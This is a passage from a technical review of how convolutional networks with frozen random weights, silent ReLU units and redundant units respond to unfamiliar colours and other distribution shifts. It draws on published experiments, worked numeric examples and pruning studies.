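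Larger filters are harder to replace with random ones. The loss from freezing grew as Gavrikov and Keuper increased the filter size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, although enough extra filters closed the gap at every size. Part of the reason is that larger filters have more weights (243 for a 9 × 9 filter on a colour image). Trained 9 × 9 filters also concentrate their weights near the centre, whereas mixtures of random filters spread them evenly. Widening the network also helps, even without extra filters in each layer. In their small CIFAR-10 network, the gap between frozen and trained filters closed at about eight times the normal width.

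Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing*, split each convolution into spatial filters that each cover one channel and 1 × 1 filters that mix the channels. When they froze the spatial filters and trained only the mixing, accuracy was slightly lower than with full training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the gap closed as they widened the network. Accuracy was far lower when they instead froze the mixing and trained the spatial filters.

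Random filters worked because they differed from one another. When Cazenavette and colleagues used the same nine random filters on every channel, accuracy dropped sharply. It dropped further with filters that average neighbouring values, and filters that copy their input unchanged failed almost completely.

Cazenavette and colleagues also left the first layer of a second type of network, the ConvMixer, at its random values. For CIFAR-10, that layer turns each pixel's red, green and blue values into 128 random mixtures. The network still performed nearly as well as its fully trained counterpart, so random weights on the colour planes do little harm in themselves, at least on photographs in which all three planes vary.

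Even mixing is not strictly necessary. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, froze all the filters and the output layer too. They trained only two numbers per channel, a scale and a shift, which batch normalisation usually applies after standardising the channel. A 110-layer ResNet reached 69.5% on CIFAR-10 in this way, compared with 93.3% when they trained everything, and an 866-layer one reached 82%. Training two randomly chosen weights per channel instead gave results 17 to 21 points lower. In the 110-layer network, 27% of the trained scales ended up within 0.01 of zero, and setting such scales to exactly zero did not affect accuracy. Training had in effect sorted the random channels into useful and useless ones and switched off the useless ones. (A frozen random layer can also leave units after it silent, a matter for the next section.)

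### Calibrated and uncalibrated randomness

In all of these experiments, signals passed through the random weights throughout training. Such weights are calibrated, meaning that they keep their initial values but training has fitted later weights to their output. The blue weights of the red-shapes network are uncalibrated because they produced no output during training that later weights could be fitted to.

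A network with two first-layer units, A and B, is enough to show the difference. Freeze both filters at their random values and average each unit's output over the image. Then train only the two output weights, so that the score is +1 for a red square and −1 for a red circle. Here are two seeds, with invented but possible numbers:

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B on a red square | 0.4 and 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.3 |
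| A and B on a red circle | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.1 |
| Trained output weights | 10 and −15 | −10 and 10 |
| Scores: red square, red circle | +1, −1 | +1, −1 |
| A and B on a blue square | 0.5 and 0.2 | 0.3 and 0.1 |
| A and B on a blue circle | 0.4 and 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.2 |
| Scores: blue square, blue circle | +2, +2.5 | −2, +1 |

The filters respond differently depending on the seed, but training finds output weights that compensate for this on red shapes, and both networks score perfectly on them. Nothing compensates for the difference on blue shapes, so the first network labels both shapes "square" and the second gets both wrong.

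The second network's units do distinguish a blue square from a blue circle. Output weights of 6 and −8 would turn their responses into the correct scores of +1 and −1. If training had included both colours and could also adjust a cut-off, the network could have added the two outputs and labelled any sum above 0.35 a square, which is correct for all four shapes. So the random blue weights could have been useful if training had included blue images to fit the output weights to them.

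Redrawing weights after training also shows the difference. New random blue weights in the second network would not change its scores on red shapes, but new red weights would. For example, if the second network kept its own output weights but had the red responses of seed 1, it would give a red square a score of −2. Both the blue and red weights are random and have not changed since initialisation, so a search for unchanged weights would find both without distinguishing them.

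A network that mixes random filters could work perfectly on red and still respond arbitrarily to blue. The coefficients a₁ and a₂ in the equation above multiply whole filters, with all three colour slices. If the training images are purely red, training sets the coefficients to make a good red slice, and the same coefficients then combine the random blue slices arbitrarily. In the networks of Cazenavette and colleagues, each spatial filter covers one channel, so the 1 × 1 weights applied to the blue plane would receive only zeros and also stay untrained. Both results follow from the arithmetic; none of these studies trained a network without one of the colours.

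Calibration is also a matter of degree, because training fits later layers to the range of outputs that a filter produces on the training images. On unfamiliar images, a filter, whether random or trained, may produce much larger outputs or new combinations with other filters.

### Perturbed images and new colours

Both recent studies tested their frozen networks on adversarial examples made with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that increases the network's error. Gavrikov and Keuper used changes of 1/255 of the pixel range on CIFAR-10 and found that networks with frozen filters became more robust as the number of random filters grew, eventually overtaking fully trained ones. At 16 and 32 times the usual number of filters, the frozen networks matched the ordinary network on clean images but were still slightly worse under attack.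 Gavrikov and Keuper consider the gain mainly of academic interest and doubt that it would persist under stronger attacks.

Cazenavette and colleagues found the same advantage for frozen spatial filters, and it also held under an attack that takes two steps instead of one. It disappeared when they also trained both kinds of network on attacked images. Smoothing the random filters made ConvMixers even more robust, raising accuracy under the strongest attack by more than 25% in relative terms without reducing accuracy on clean images.

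These results are compatible with the proof by Melamed and colleagues that frozen random weights make a network vulnerable to adversarial examples. The proof concerns uncalibrated weights on directions that no training input uses, whereas the frozen filters in the experiments received varied photographs throughout training. Together, the findings suggest that the effect of a random weight depends on whether it carried signal in training. The experiments do not test this directly because they did not separate used from unused directions.

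Evidence on changes of colour is closer to the subject but weaker. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents to play *Super Mario Bros.* without the game's score. A convolutional network turned each frame into a list of features, a second network learned to predict the features of the next frame, and the agent received a reward when the prediction was poor. In one version the first network kept its random initial values, and in another they trained it to identify the agent's action from the frames before and after it.

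They trained agents on the game's first level and then continued training on a new one. Earlier training helped with both random and learned features on Level 1-2, which had the same blue daytime background as the first level. On Level 1-3, which had night-time colours, it helped only with learned features. One would expect this if the second network had been calibrated to the random features of daytime frames and the night colours changed those features too much.

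Other explanations fit too. The levels also differ in layout, and Burda and colleagues describe the move to the night level as considerably harder. The random features determined only the reward, and the agent chose its actions with a separate network that was trained in both versions. The agents kept learning in the new level, so the experiment measured how much earlier training helped rather than how the network first responded to the new colours. Burda and colleagues regard the result as preliminary and call for tests on a wider variety of environments.

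## Can unfamiliar inputs switch on silent units?

A silent unit's pre-activation, the sum that enters its ReLU, is never above zero on training images, but an unfamiliar image can push it above zero and switch the unit on. Whether this matters in real networks depends on how many units are silent and how large their weights still are.

### Why silent units stop learning

For a unit with pre-activation z, the gradients of its weights are sums over all positions and images of

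incoming weight: error signal × (1 if z > 0, otherwise 0) × incoming value

outgoing weight: next layer's error signal × max(0, z)

If z is never positive, every term is zero, and only weight decay still changes these weights.

*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), a study of units that respond to particular classes, states that a silent unit's output will "forever remain zero". This is true of a first-layer unit under plain gradient descent as long as it receives only training images, because those images do not change. In later layers, the incoming values change as the earlier layers train, so a silent unit can recover, but few do. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues tracked silent units in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. With Adam, over 99% of the units that fell silent never recovered. With ordinary gradient descent plus momentum, about 75% were still silent at the end. Most recoveries came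 when the learning rate dropped, and most of the recovered units soon fell silent again.

### A unit that is silent on red and active on blue

Take a filter that covers a single pixel, with weights of −1, 0 and 1 on red, green and blue and a bias of −0.2. Its pre-activation is

z = blue − red − 0.2

When red is at least as bright as blue, z is −0.2 or lower, so the unit is silent on black, white, grey, red, yellow, green and magenta. A network could train on all of these colours without the unit firing. On pure blue, z is 0.8, so the unit outputs 0.8.

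In the space of all colours, z = 0 is a flat boundary with the training colours on one side and 32% of all possible colours on the other. Because z is a weighted sum, blending colours that leave the unit silent produces another colour that leaves it silent, so no mixture of training colours can switch it on. However, a brighter version of a training colour can switch it on. For example, z is −0.1 when red is 0.2 and blue is 0.3, but +0.1 at three times the brightness.

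Some silent units cannot fire on any image. For pixel values between 0 and 1, the highest possible pre-activation is the bias plus all the positive weights. If the blue weight in the example were 0.1 instead of 1, that maximum would be −0.1. Later layers receive channels with no fixed upper limit but also no negative values, so a unit there is permanently off if its bias and all its weights are negative. (Feature visualisation, which searches for images that activate a unit, can succeed with a silent unit only if it is not of this kind.)

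We can work out how common such units would be in a simple version of the red-shapes network, where first-layer filters cover one pixel each and start with PyTorch's default weights and biases. Three in eight filters start out silent on both red and black, and without weight decay they never change. Two in nine of these silent filters, or one in twelve of all filters, fire on pure blue. Fewer filters start out silent if they are 3 × 3, because the edges of the shapes produce many different patterns of red and a silent filter has to be off for all of them.

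The unit's effect on the output depends on its outgoing weights. If the example unit's weight into the next layer is 0.5, a blue patch adds 0.4 to that layer's sum. If the unit has always been silent, that weight is a random starting value. If the unit fell silent later, the weight is partly learned, but the rest of the network has since trained without its output, so the response to blue is still uncalibrated in the sense of the previous section.

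Weight decay weakens the response. If it halves the filter, the bias and the outgoing weight, the blue patch adds 0.1 instead of 0.4. Many programs exempt biases from decay, which can leave the unit unable to fire. In the example, this happens once the weights have shrunk to a fifth of their original size, which takes about 32,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay coefficient of 0.0005.

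### What makes units fall silent

Large updates can push a unit's pre-activation below zero on every training image. Evci caused this in a small convolutional network by raising the learning rate of one unit's filter for a few isolated steps. Not every attempt worked, but a unit that died this way usually stayed dead for the rest of training.

The ordinary noise of training has a similar effect. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues model a unit as a random walk that starts at a distance w₀ from the silent region and stops for good when it gets there. With a learning rate of η, the chance that the unit is still active after t steps is

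erf(w₀ / √(2ηt))

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 to 1. If w₀ equals √(ηt), the typical distance such a walk covers, the chance is 68%. At a tenth of that distance it is 8%. The model implies that every unit eventually falls silent, which does not happen in practice. The number of silent units jumps early in training and then levels off, because the gradients shrink as the network fits its data.

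The walk is one-sided because silent units receive no updates that could bring them back. To test this, Dufort-Labbé and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Adding random noise to all the weights left far fewer units silent than adding it only to the weights of active units.

A large average input is another cause. Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, studied agents that play Atari games through convolutional layers with frozen random weights. The silent units were in the layer after these, which is dense, meaning that each of its 64 units reads all 3,136 outputs of the convolutional layers. Norton measures the inputs to this layer by their offset:

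offset = length of the average input / √(sum of the variances of all inputs)

With a large offset, the inputs form a tight group far from zero. A unit's boundary usually misses this group, so the unit is either on for every screen or off for every screen. In Pong, where most of the screen is a bright, constant background, the median offset was 27.5. At that offset, the boundary of a unit with random weights and no bias has only about a 6% chance of passing within two typical spreads of the group's centre, compared with 95% at an offset of 1.

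Norton tested this by subtracting the average screen from every Pong screen before training. This raised the number of live units from 3–6 to 59–63, out of 64. The subtraction also changed the overall size of the inputs, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the offset. Norton kept the size constant when varying the offset in sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a language model's internal activations as sums of a few learned items. The share of dead units still rose from 0.2% at the normal offset to 84% at four times the normal offset.

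Units that are off because their weights add up to a negative number on the usual background may be especially easy to switch on. A new background colour changes that number across the whole screen, and could do so for many units at once. Norton changed the offset before training, so the experiments do not show what a new background does to a trained network.

The number of inputs to a unit also matters, because one step of Adam can change each weight by about the learning rate, and the effects add up if all the changes point the same way. At Norton's learning rate of 0.00025 and with inputs of about 1, a single step could move the pre-activation by 0.78 in a unit with 3,136 inputs but only by 0.016 in one with 64. In Breakout, the layer with 3,136 inputs lost a median of 75% of its units, and the next layer, with 64 inputs, lost 27%. Norton considers this evidence weaker than the evidence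 for the offset, because another explanation also predicts greater losses in the first of these layers.

Penalties on large weights also silence units, especially those that are already rarely active. In a simplified model of a single unit, Douglas and Yu (2018), in *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, found that the distance between most of its weights and their final values shrinks in proportion to (1 − ηp)^k, where η is the learning rate, p is the share of inputs on which the unit is active, and k is the number of steps. For a small η, a unit that is active on 5% of inputs learns ten times more slowly than one that is active on half of them, but a weight penalty acts on both at every step. Mehta, Kim and Theobalt (2018), in *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks*, propose that the penalty can therefore outweigh the few corrections a rarely active unit receives and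 remove the unit entirely.

Penalties that directly favour sparse or selective activity can also kill units. Norton cites work by Simon, Adams and Zou in which a strong sparsity penalty killed units in sparse autoencoders. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, the number of dead units in a ResNet-20 rose roughly in proportion to how strongly training favoured class-selective units. Leaky ReLU, which lets a small fraction of each negative value through, eliminated the dead units.

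### Batch normalisation makes silence more permanent

With batch normalisation, the ReLU receives γx̂ + β, where x̂ is the channel's standardised sum and γ and β are the learned scale and shift. If γ is positive, the unit is active only where x̂ exceeds −β/γ. Without batch normalisation, changes in earlier layers could raise the sums and reactivate a silent unit. Standardisation removes any overall shift or stretch in the sums, so a silent unit's x̂ tends to stay below the threshold.

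Weight decay shrinks γ and β, batch normalisation's scale and shift parameters. In *How Does BN Increase Collapsed Neural Network Filters?*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2020) compared VGG11 with and without batch normalisation. Only the version with it had a distinct group of filters with weights near zero. In their experiments, such filters appeared only from the second round of training onwards, when the learning rate jumped back up from its minimum. Networks trained further on new data may therefore contain more of them.

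Suppose a unit has γ = 0.5 and β = −2, so it switches on only when x̂ exceeds 4, and that no training image produces a value that high. A new colour that produces an x̂ of 6 switches the unit on with an output of 1. If weight decay has shrunk γ and β to a thousandth of these values, the threshold is still 4 and the new colour still switches the unit on, but the output is only 0.001 and has almost no effect.

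### How many units are silent?

Mehta and colleagues used the strictest definition. They counted a filter as inactive if its largest output over all training images was at most 10⁻¹², and separately counted filters whose scale γ was below 0.001 in size. Their network had seven convolutional layers with batch normalisation and 1,856 filters in total. These are some of the results on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs:

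| Optimiser and L2 penalty on the weights | Inactive filters | Filters with scale near zero | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum, 0.00001 | 0% | 0% | 10.5% |
| Gradient descent with momentum, 0.001 | 27% | 27% | 21.8% |
| Adam, none | 3% | 0% | 11.0% |
| Adam, 0.000001 | 24% | 24% | 10.9% |
| Adam, 0.0001 | 71% | 70% | 10.5% |

The share of silent filters can therefore range from zero to 71% among networks with the same test error. Wherever there was a penalty, the shares in the two middle columns are nearly equal, which suggests that the scale of almost all the silent filters had also collapsed. An unfamiliar image could switch these filters on, but they would hardly change the output. The exception is Adam without a penalty, which left roughly 50 silent filters whose scale had not collapsed. These are the most likely to produce a noticeable response.

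A network can have few silent filters overall but many in its first layer, which matters most for colour. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, gradient descent with a penalty of 0.0005 left 4% of all filters with a scale near zero, but 64% of first-layer filters.

Harder tasks left fewer silent filters. With Adam and a penalty of 0.0001, the share of silent filters fell from 71% on CIFAR-10 to 47% on CIFAR-100, and on ImageNet there were none. Mehta and colleagues also trained the network on greyscale renderings of 30 kinds of object. About 70% of the filters were silent when the backgrounds were clean, and 57% when they were cluttered. If this pattern holds more widely, networks trained on the simple artificial images used in many experiments on unseen colours would have more silent units than networks trained on photographs.

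Dufort-Labbé and colleagues used a looser threshold, counting a filter as dead if its output stayed below 0.01. They report that a significant fraction of the 3,904 filters in their ResNet-18 died during training on CIFAR-10, particularly at high learning rates. Their pruning method, which removes dead units during training, checks only 512 training images by default. This was accurate enough for pruning, but a unit that is off for 512 images may still fire on a rare image.

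Norton's main rule counts a unit as dead if it is active on fewer than 1% of a fixed set of screens. By this rule, 58 to 61 of the 64 units were dead in the Pong agents with unaltered screens. Some of these units may have fired occasionally, so they are not necessarily all silent. The figures also come from a dense layer, so they provide little evidence of how common silent units are in convolutional layers.

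Many more units are silent on one class than on all of them. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026), in *Topological Neural Collapse*, trained fully connected networks, without convolutions, on four image datasets. They call a unit dead in a class if it is never active on that class's training images. In the last hidden layer, which had 4,096 units, an average of 24% of units were dead in a given class for CIFAR-10, 26% and 29% for two simpler datasets, and 56% for CIFAR-100. But on CIFAR-100, 4,095 of the 4,096 units were dead in some classes and active in others, so at most about one unit was silent on the whole training set.

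A unit that is silent only on squares still trains on circles. If a blue square activates it, the later layers receive a signal they have learned to treat, perhaps, as evidence of a circle. The network may give a wrong answer, but training kept adjusting the weights that produced it.

### Evidence that silent units fire on unfamiliar images

The claim that unfamiliar inputs can reactivate silent units is derived from the arithmetic of ReLU, not from large-scale measurements. A literature search found no experiment that identified a convolutional network's silent units and then counted how many fired on out-of-distribution images, although one may exist.

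The closest claim is in *Neuron Coverage-Guided Domain Generalization* (2021), which proposes a training method for unfamiliar kinds of images. It cites earlier findings that out-of-distribution images activate different units from the training images, and suggests that units inactive in training can cause errors when such images trigger them. The paper offers this as motivation for its method, not as a count of such units. It also rescales each layer's outputs to run from 0 to 1 for every input, and calls a unit activated only if its rescaled output exceeds a threshold. If three units output 0, 1 and 10, the middle one is rescaled to 0.1, so with a threshold of 0.2 it counts as inactive even though it is firing.

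*Neuron Activation Coverage* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) showed that the behaviour of units can largely separate familiar from unfamiliar images on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Its measure combines a unit's output with its influence on the network's decision, and detected unfamiliar images better than 21 earlier methods. Unfamiliar images therefore produce unusual activity, but the difference could come entirely from units that are also active on training images, at other levels or in other combinations.

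According to *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* (2023), Hein and colleagues showed theoretically in 2019 that ReLU networks can produce arbitrarily high activations on inputs far from the training data. The result does not concern silent units in particular, and real images cannot be arbitrarily far from the training data because pixel values have an upper limit.

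Norton provides a little indirect evidence. More units were live on screens from an agent's own games than on screens from random play, so some units that looked dead on one set were active on the other, even though both sets came from the same game. This confirms that whether a unit is silent depends on the images used to test it, but it does not show how silent units in a trained network respond to a colour they have never received.

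## Do redundant units still agree on unfamiliar images?

Redundant units respond alike to the training images, but they may detect different features. For example, if red and corners always appear together in training, a unit that detects red will agree with one that detects corners until an image has only one of those features.

Take again the training set of red squares and green circles. Unit A outputs 1 on squares of any colour and 0 on circles. Unit B outputs 1 on red shapes of any form and 0 on green ones. The last layer computes

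score = a × A + b × B − 0.5

and a positive score means "square". On the training images A and B are always equal, so, as before, any two weights with a + b = 1 fit equally well:

| Weights a and b | Red square | Green circle | Green square | Red circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.3 |

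The first network classifies the new images by shape and the third by colour, while the second's output falls exactly on the boundary between the two classes. Training on more red squares and green circles would not make the networks agree, because each repeats an equation that all three already satisfy.

Under plain gradient descent, the seed determines which of these networks training produces. Weight decay gradually shrinks the difference between a and b, which moves the trained network towards the undecided network for every seed.

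How strongly each unit responds also affects the result. Suppose B outputs 2 on red shapes instead of 1. Each update then changes b twice as much as a, and B's larger output doubles the effect again. Starting from zero, training ends at a = 0.2 and b = 0.4, so B supplies four fifths of the signal and the network classifies by colour. With small initial weights, nearly every seed would give this result. A response can therefore recur across seeds even though the training data do not require it.

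### When training includes a few exceptions

Cues in real data seldom go together without exception. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, worked out how much a few exceptions help. In their simplest case, one cue (call it shape) always matches the label, and a second (colour) matches it in a share p of the training examples. Both cues take the values +1 and −1. A linear classifier starts from zero and trains for a time t with an exponential loss, which penalises wrong answers steeply. The ratio of its colour weight to its shape weight is then

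(M − E) / (M + E)

where M = ln(1 + 2pt) is the size of the score on examples whose colour matches the label. E, the size of the score on the exceptions, follows the same formula with 1 − p in place of p.

For three values of p, the formula gives these ratios:

| Training time t | Colour matches in 90% | Colour matches in 99% | Colour always matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 1 |
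| 1,000,000 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 1 |

Without exceptions, the colour weight stays at least as large as the shape weight. With exceptions, the ratio of colour weight to shape weight tends to zero, but a hundred times as much training only roughly halves it. At a ratio of 0.30, shape outweighs colour as long as the colour cue is as strong as it was in training. A cue more than 3.3 times that strength can reverse the answer.

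To check this slow correction in a real network, Nagarajan and colleagues drew coloured lines on CIFAR-10 photographs, using ten colour patterns, one for each class. They copied 5,000 photographs ten times, once with each pattern, so the pattern carried no information about the class. They then made a second training set by duplicating the images whose pattern matched their class until these made up about 90% of the total. This added no new photographs, but a ResNet trained on the second set relied more on the lines than one trained on the first. Even the network trained on the first set was not completely robust to changes in the lines, which makes them suspect further causes specific to neural networks.

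In other tasks, a classifier would still use colour after unlimited training. With losses of this kind, a linear classifier gradually approaches the one with the smallest weights that gets every training example right by a fixed margin. Nagarajan and colleagues found on images of digits and on CIFAR-10 that fitting more examples takes larger weights. A classifier can therefore save on weight by handling most examples partly through colour, and making its shape weights only large enough for the few exceptions. Let r be the size of the shape weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all examples. Leaving out small correction terms, they prove that

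1 − 2√r ≤ colour weight ≤ 1/r − 1

With r = 0.04, the colour weight is at least 0.6, so reversing the colour cue changes the score by at least 1.2, more than the required margin of 1. With r = 0.8, the colour weight is at most 0.25. Neither this result nor the formula for slow training involves random initial weights.

### A line in the third colour plane

Nagarajan and colleagues also tested a feature unrelated to the label. They added a vertical line to the middle of the third colour plane of every CIFAR-10 image. The line added 0.2 to the pixel values in some training sets and 1.0 in others, on a scale where ordinary pixels run from 0 to 1. At test time they varied this amount between −4 and 4. To fit that range, they added 4 to every value in the third plane and divided by 9, which reduced the photograph's contrast in that plane to a ninth of the original. They trained a 20-layer ResNet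 for 200 epochs and averaged the results over at least five runs.

Brightening the line at test time, as a faulty camera might, lowered accuracy by at least 27%. In a control experiment, the third plane contained only the line, without the photograph, and changing the line's brightness had no effect on accuracy.

A small example shows why the faint copy matters. Reduce the photograph to a single number x, which is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The first two planes supply x, and the third supplies x + s, where s is the brightness of the line. During training s is always 1. Units that read the third plane are then redundant with units that read the others, and training may divide the weight equally between them:

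score = ½x + ½(x + s) − ½

With s = 1, the bias of −½ cancels the line's contribution and the score is x. With s = 4, the score is x + 1.5, so images of the second class score +0.5 and the network misclassifies them. In the control, the third plane supplies only s, which is the same for both classes. During training, a weight on that plane can do only what the bias can already do, so there is no reason for it to grow.

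The failure therefore comes from trained weights. Because the photograph was present in the third plane, the network learned to use that plane, and the brighter line then affected the output through the same weights. The control's training images contained only one brightness of line, so they did not determine how the network should respond to another, and part of that response could still depend on the initial weights. Any remaining effect of the initial weights was too weak to lower the accuracy, perhaps because the line covers only one of 32 columns or because weight decay had shrunk the weights.

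The small example does not explain the size of the drop, because by the arithmetic of units A and B, a copy at one ninth of the contrast would supply only 1/81 as much signal as a full-strength one. Nagarajan and colleagues found it remarkable that the network gave such a faint copy so much weight. One possible reason is an optimiser such as Adam, whose rescaling favours faint inputs more than plain gradient descent does.

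Two variations fit their explanation. Networks trained with a vertical line on half the images and a horizontal line on the other half were more robust to changes in brightness. Random noise did not cause the failure that the line did, which they attribute to the noise not lining up with the learned weights.

### The same image in another colour

A further experiment by Nagarajan and colleagues comes closer to testing an unseen colour. They took 18,000 training photographs of cats and dogs, left the red plane blank, and split a greyscale version of each one between the blue and green planes. Bluish images had 95% of the strength in blue and 5% in green, and greenish images had the reverse. Only about 20 training images were greenish, and the colour was unrelated to the animal. When all the test images were greenish, a ResNet's accuracy fell by at least 20%. The drop was smaller when a tenth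 of the training images were greenish.

Here, too, the blue and green planes carry the same information at different strengths. In a linear model that starts from zero and trains only on bluish images, the blue weights grow 19 times as large as the green ones. A bluish image then produces a signal proportional to 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, while the same image in green produces one proportional to 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, about a tenth as large. The greenish image's score still has the correct sign, but a badly placed bias or some leftover random weight could easily outweigh it.

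An experiment on digits comes close to testing the leftover weights directly. A fully connected network was trained to distinguish the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with each image spread over two input planes. In the control version, both planes contained the same image at half strength. Under plain gradient descent, as explained earlier, such training leaves the differences between the two planes' weights at their random initial values. After training, Nagarajan and colleagues moved the whole digit into the second plane, so that those differences affected the network's output. Performance remained robust. It dropped more when the training digits had been mainly in the first plane, which had caused training to update the two planes' weights differently.

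The random differences probably did little harm because the trained part of the response was still there. Let u and v be the weights on the two planes. The response to the moved digit is

v × x = ½(u + v) × x + ½(v − u) × x

The first term is the response to the original training image, and only the second is left over from the initialisation. When a network trained on pure red is shown a blue square, there is no first term. The digit results suggest that leftover weights matter most when an unfamiliar input removes or weakens the learned signal. However, these results come from one fairly small network without convolutions.

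Many weak cues can also add up to a strong one. In another two-plane version of the digit task, each pixel of the second plane was either off or faintly on, and it matched the label with a probability of only 55% or 60%. Removing any one pixel would have changed almost nothing, but even at 55%, a majority vote among all 784 pixels is right more than 99% of the time. When Nagarajan and colleagues then made every pixel contradict the label, accuracy dropped to zero. Weakly used units could have a similar joint effect if an unfamiliar input shifted many of them in the same direction, and ablating them one at a time would not reveal it.

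### Equal test scores, different networks

All of these failures recur, at least broadly, when the same network is retrained on the same data. D'Amour and colleagues looked for differences between seeds by retraining standard photograph classifiers, with 50 runs of ResNet-50 and 30 runs of BiT, a larger model that starts from a network pre-trained on many more images. Runs of the same model had nearly equal accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Their accuracy varied more on ImageNet-C, which adds blur, noise and other corruptions to the photographs, and on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and places.

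We therefore cannot use ordinary test scores to predict which of these runs will do best on changed images. D'Amour and colleagues give further examples from medical imaging, language processing, clinical risk prediction and genomics. The results on photographs measure only the networks' outputs. Redundant units that stop agreeing on the changed images could explain them, but so could silent units, leftover weights or different solutions in the later layers.

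*Exploring AI Model Diversity*, a blog post, describes a small experiment that looked inside convolutional networks with similar scores. Each network has to distinguish patterns left by Conway's Game of Life from those left by HighLife, a variant with slightly different rules. The input is a 128 × 128 board in two channels. The network applies an initial convolution and then three main layers, each of which adds its output to a running result. The author trained 128 copies with the same data and settings, then analyzed ten more closely, five whose performance fell least when their last two main layers were swapped and five whose performance fell most.

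The swap exchanged whole layers but did not change the input channels or the individual units within each layer. Normally each layer halves the resolution of the board, so the same filter spans different distances in different layers. The author removed this halving and spread the filter weights apart to compensate, so that each layer could work in the other's place. The ten networks had error rates of roughly 1.5% to 2.3% before the swap and 4.2% to 51% after it. Guessing would give an error rate of about 50%.

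Networks that seem equivalent on the test set can therefore organise the same task quite differently. The author's best guess is that whether a network represents the main features in the same way across layers depends on its initialisation. At first the networks seemed to fall into two types, but further tests showed a continuous range, and results from other methods of analysis hardly correlated with tolerance to swapping. The ten networks were chosen for being extreme, so they show a wider range than a random ten would. The experiment also changed the networks rather than the images, so it doesn't show whether those that tolerated the swap would respond differently to an unfamiliar board.

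### Removing weights that seemed dispensable

Pruning larger classifiers is another way to look for hidden differences. It sets a large share of a network's weights to zero, often with little loss of accuracy on ordinary test images. If those weights contributed nothing, the pruned network should behave the same as the original on unusual images too.

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, tested this with 30 training runs at each level of pruning. They gradually removed the weights closest to zero during training, so the remaining weights could adapt. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, removing half the weights lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 75.9%, and removing 90% lowered it to 72.6%.

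These losses fell unevenly on the 1,000 classes. Accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the average for 170 classes at 50% pruning and for 637 at 90%. About 50 classes would pass the significance test by chance alone. Storing the weights with 16 bits instead of 32, which hardly alters them, gave 58 such classes, and 30% pruning gave 68. The evidence for uneven damage is therefore weak for light pruning but much stronger at higher levels.

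Hooker and colleagues also looked for images on which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from that of the unpruned networks. At 90% pruning, these made up 10.3% of the ImageNet test images, 2.2% of CIFAR-10 and 16.2% of CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits that the networks sorted by hair colour. The affected ImageNet images were already difficult for unpruned networks, which classified only 39.8% of them correctly. In a study with 85 volunteers, 44% of the affected images required a distinction between very similar classes and about 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the other images in each case.

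The 16-bit networks, again used as a baseline, disagreed with the originals on 2,019 images, compared with 5,136 for the 90% pruned networks. Much of the pruned networks' disagreement may therefore be ordinary variation between groups of networks on ambiguous images.

On corrupted photographs, the effect of pruning depended strongly on the type of corruption:

| ImageNet test images | Unpruned | 70% pruned | 90% pruned | Relative loss at 90% |
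|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7% | 75.0% | 72.6% | 5% |
| Changed brightness | 69.5% | 67.5% | 64.1% | 8% |
| Changed contrast | 42.3% | 41.3% | 38.0% | 10% |
| Gaussian noise | 45.4% | 42.0% | 32.9% | 28% |
| Impulse noise | 42.2% | 37.9% | 25.3% | 40% |

Gaussian noise adds a small random amount to every value, and impulse noise replaces scattered pixels with extreme ones. Pruning reduced accuracy far more on noisy images than on ordinary ones. It reduced accuracy only slightly more on images with altered brightness or contrast, the closest changes in the table to a change of colour. Hooker and colleagues also used ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs selected because classifiers get them wrong. Pruning lowered accuracy there from 0.89% to 0.36%, a large relative loss but only about half a percentage point.

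They conclude that much of a network's apparently excess capacity helps with atypical and unfamiliar images. If dispensable weights mainly added random responses, removing them would have improved the results, which is almost the opposite of this finding. However, the method removes weights because they are small, so it does not separate untrained weights from trained ones with a weak effect. An untrained weight with a large initial value could also survive the pruning.

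In *Lost in Pruning*, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) instead alternated between removing weights from a trained network and retraining it. Across several networks and datasets, the share of weights they could remove without hurting performance varied considerably between tasks, including tests with noise and out-of-distribution images. They therefore question how much of a network's capacity is superfluous.

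But *A Winning Hand* (2021) argues that compression can improve robustness to out-of-distribution images. The choice of method appears to matter. The gains came from "lottery ticket"-style methods, which search for a small subnetwork that can itself be trained to high accuracy. Gradually removing small weights, as in Hooker's experiments, did not produce these gains. Two pruned networks of the same size can therefore differ in robustness, so the number of weights removed is a poor guide to what the network has lost.

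### Strong activations and weak connections

Pruning experiments measure the network's accuracy. Research on detecting unfamiliar images examines why a network can be confident about an image that belongs to none of its classes. Two methods from this field deal with unusually active and weakly used units.

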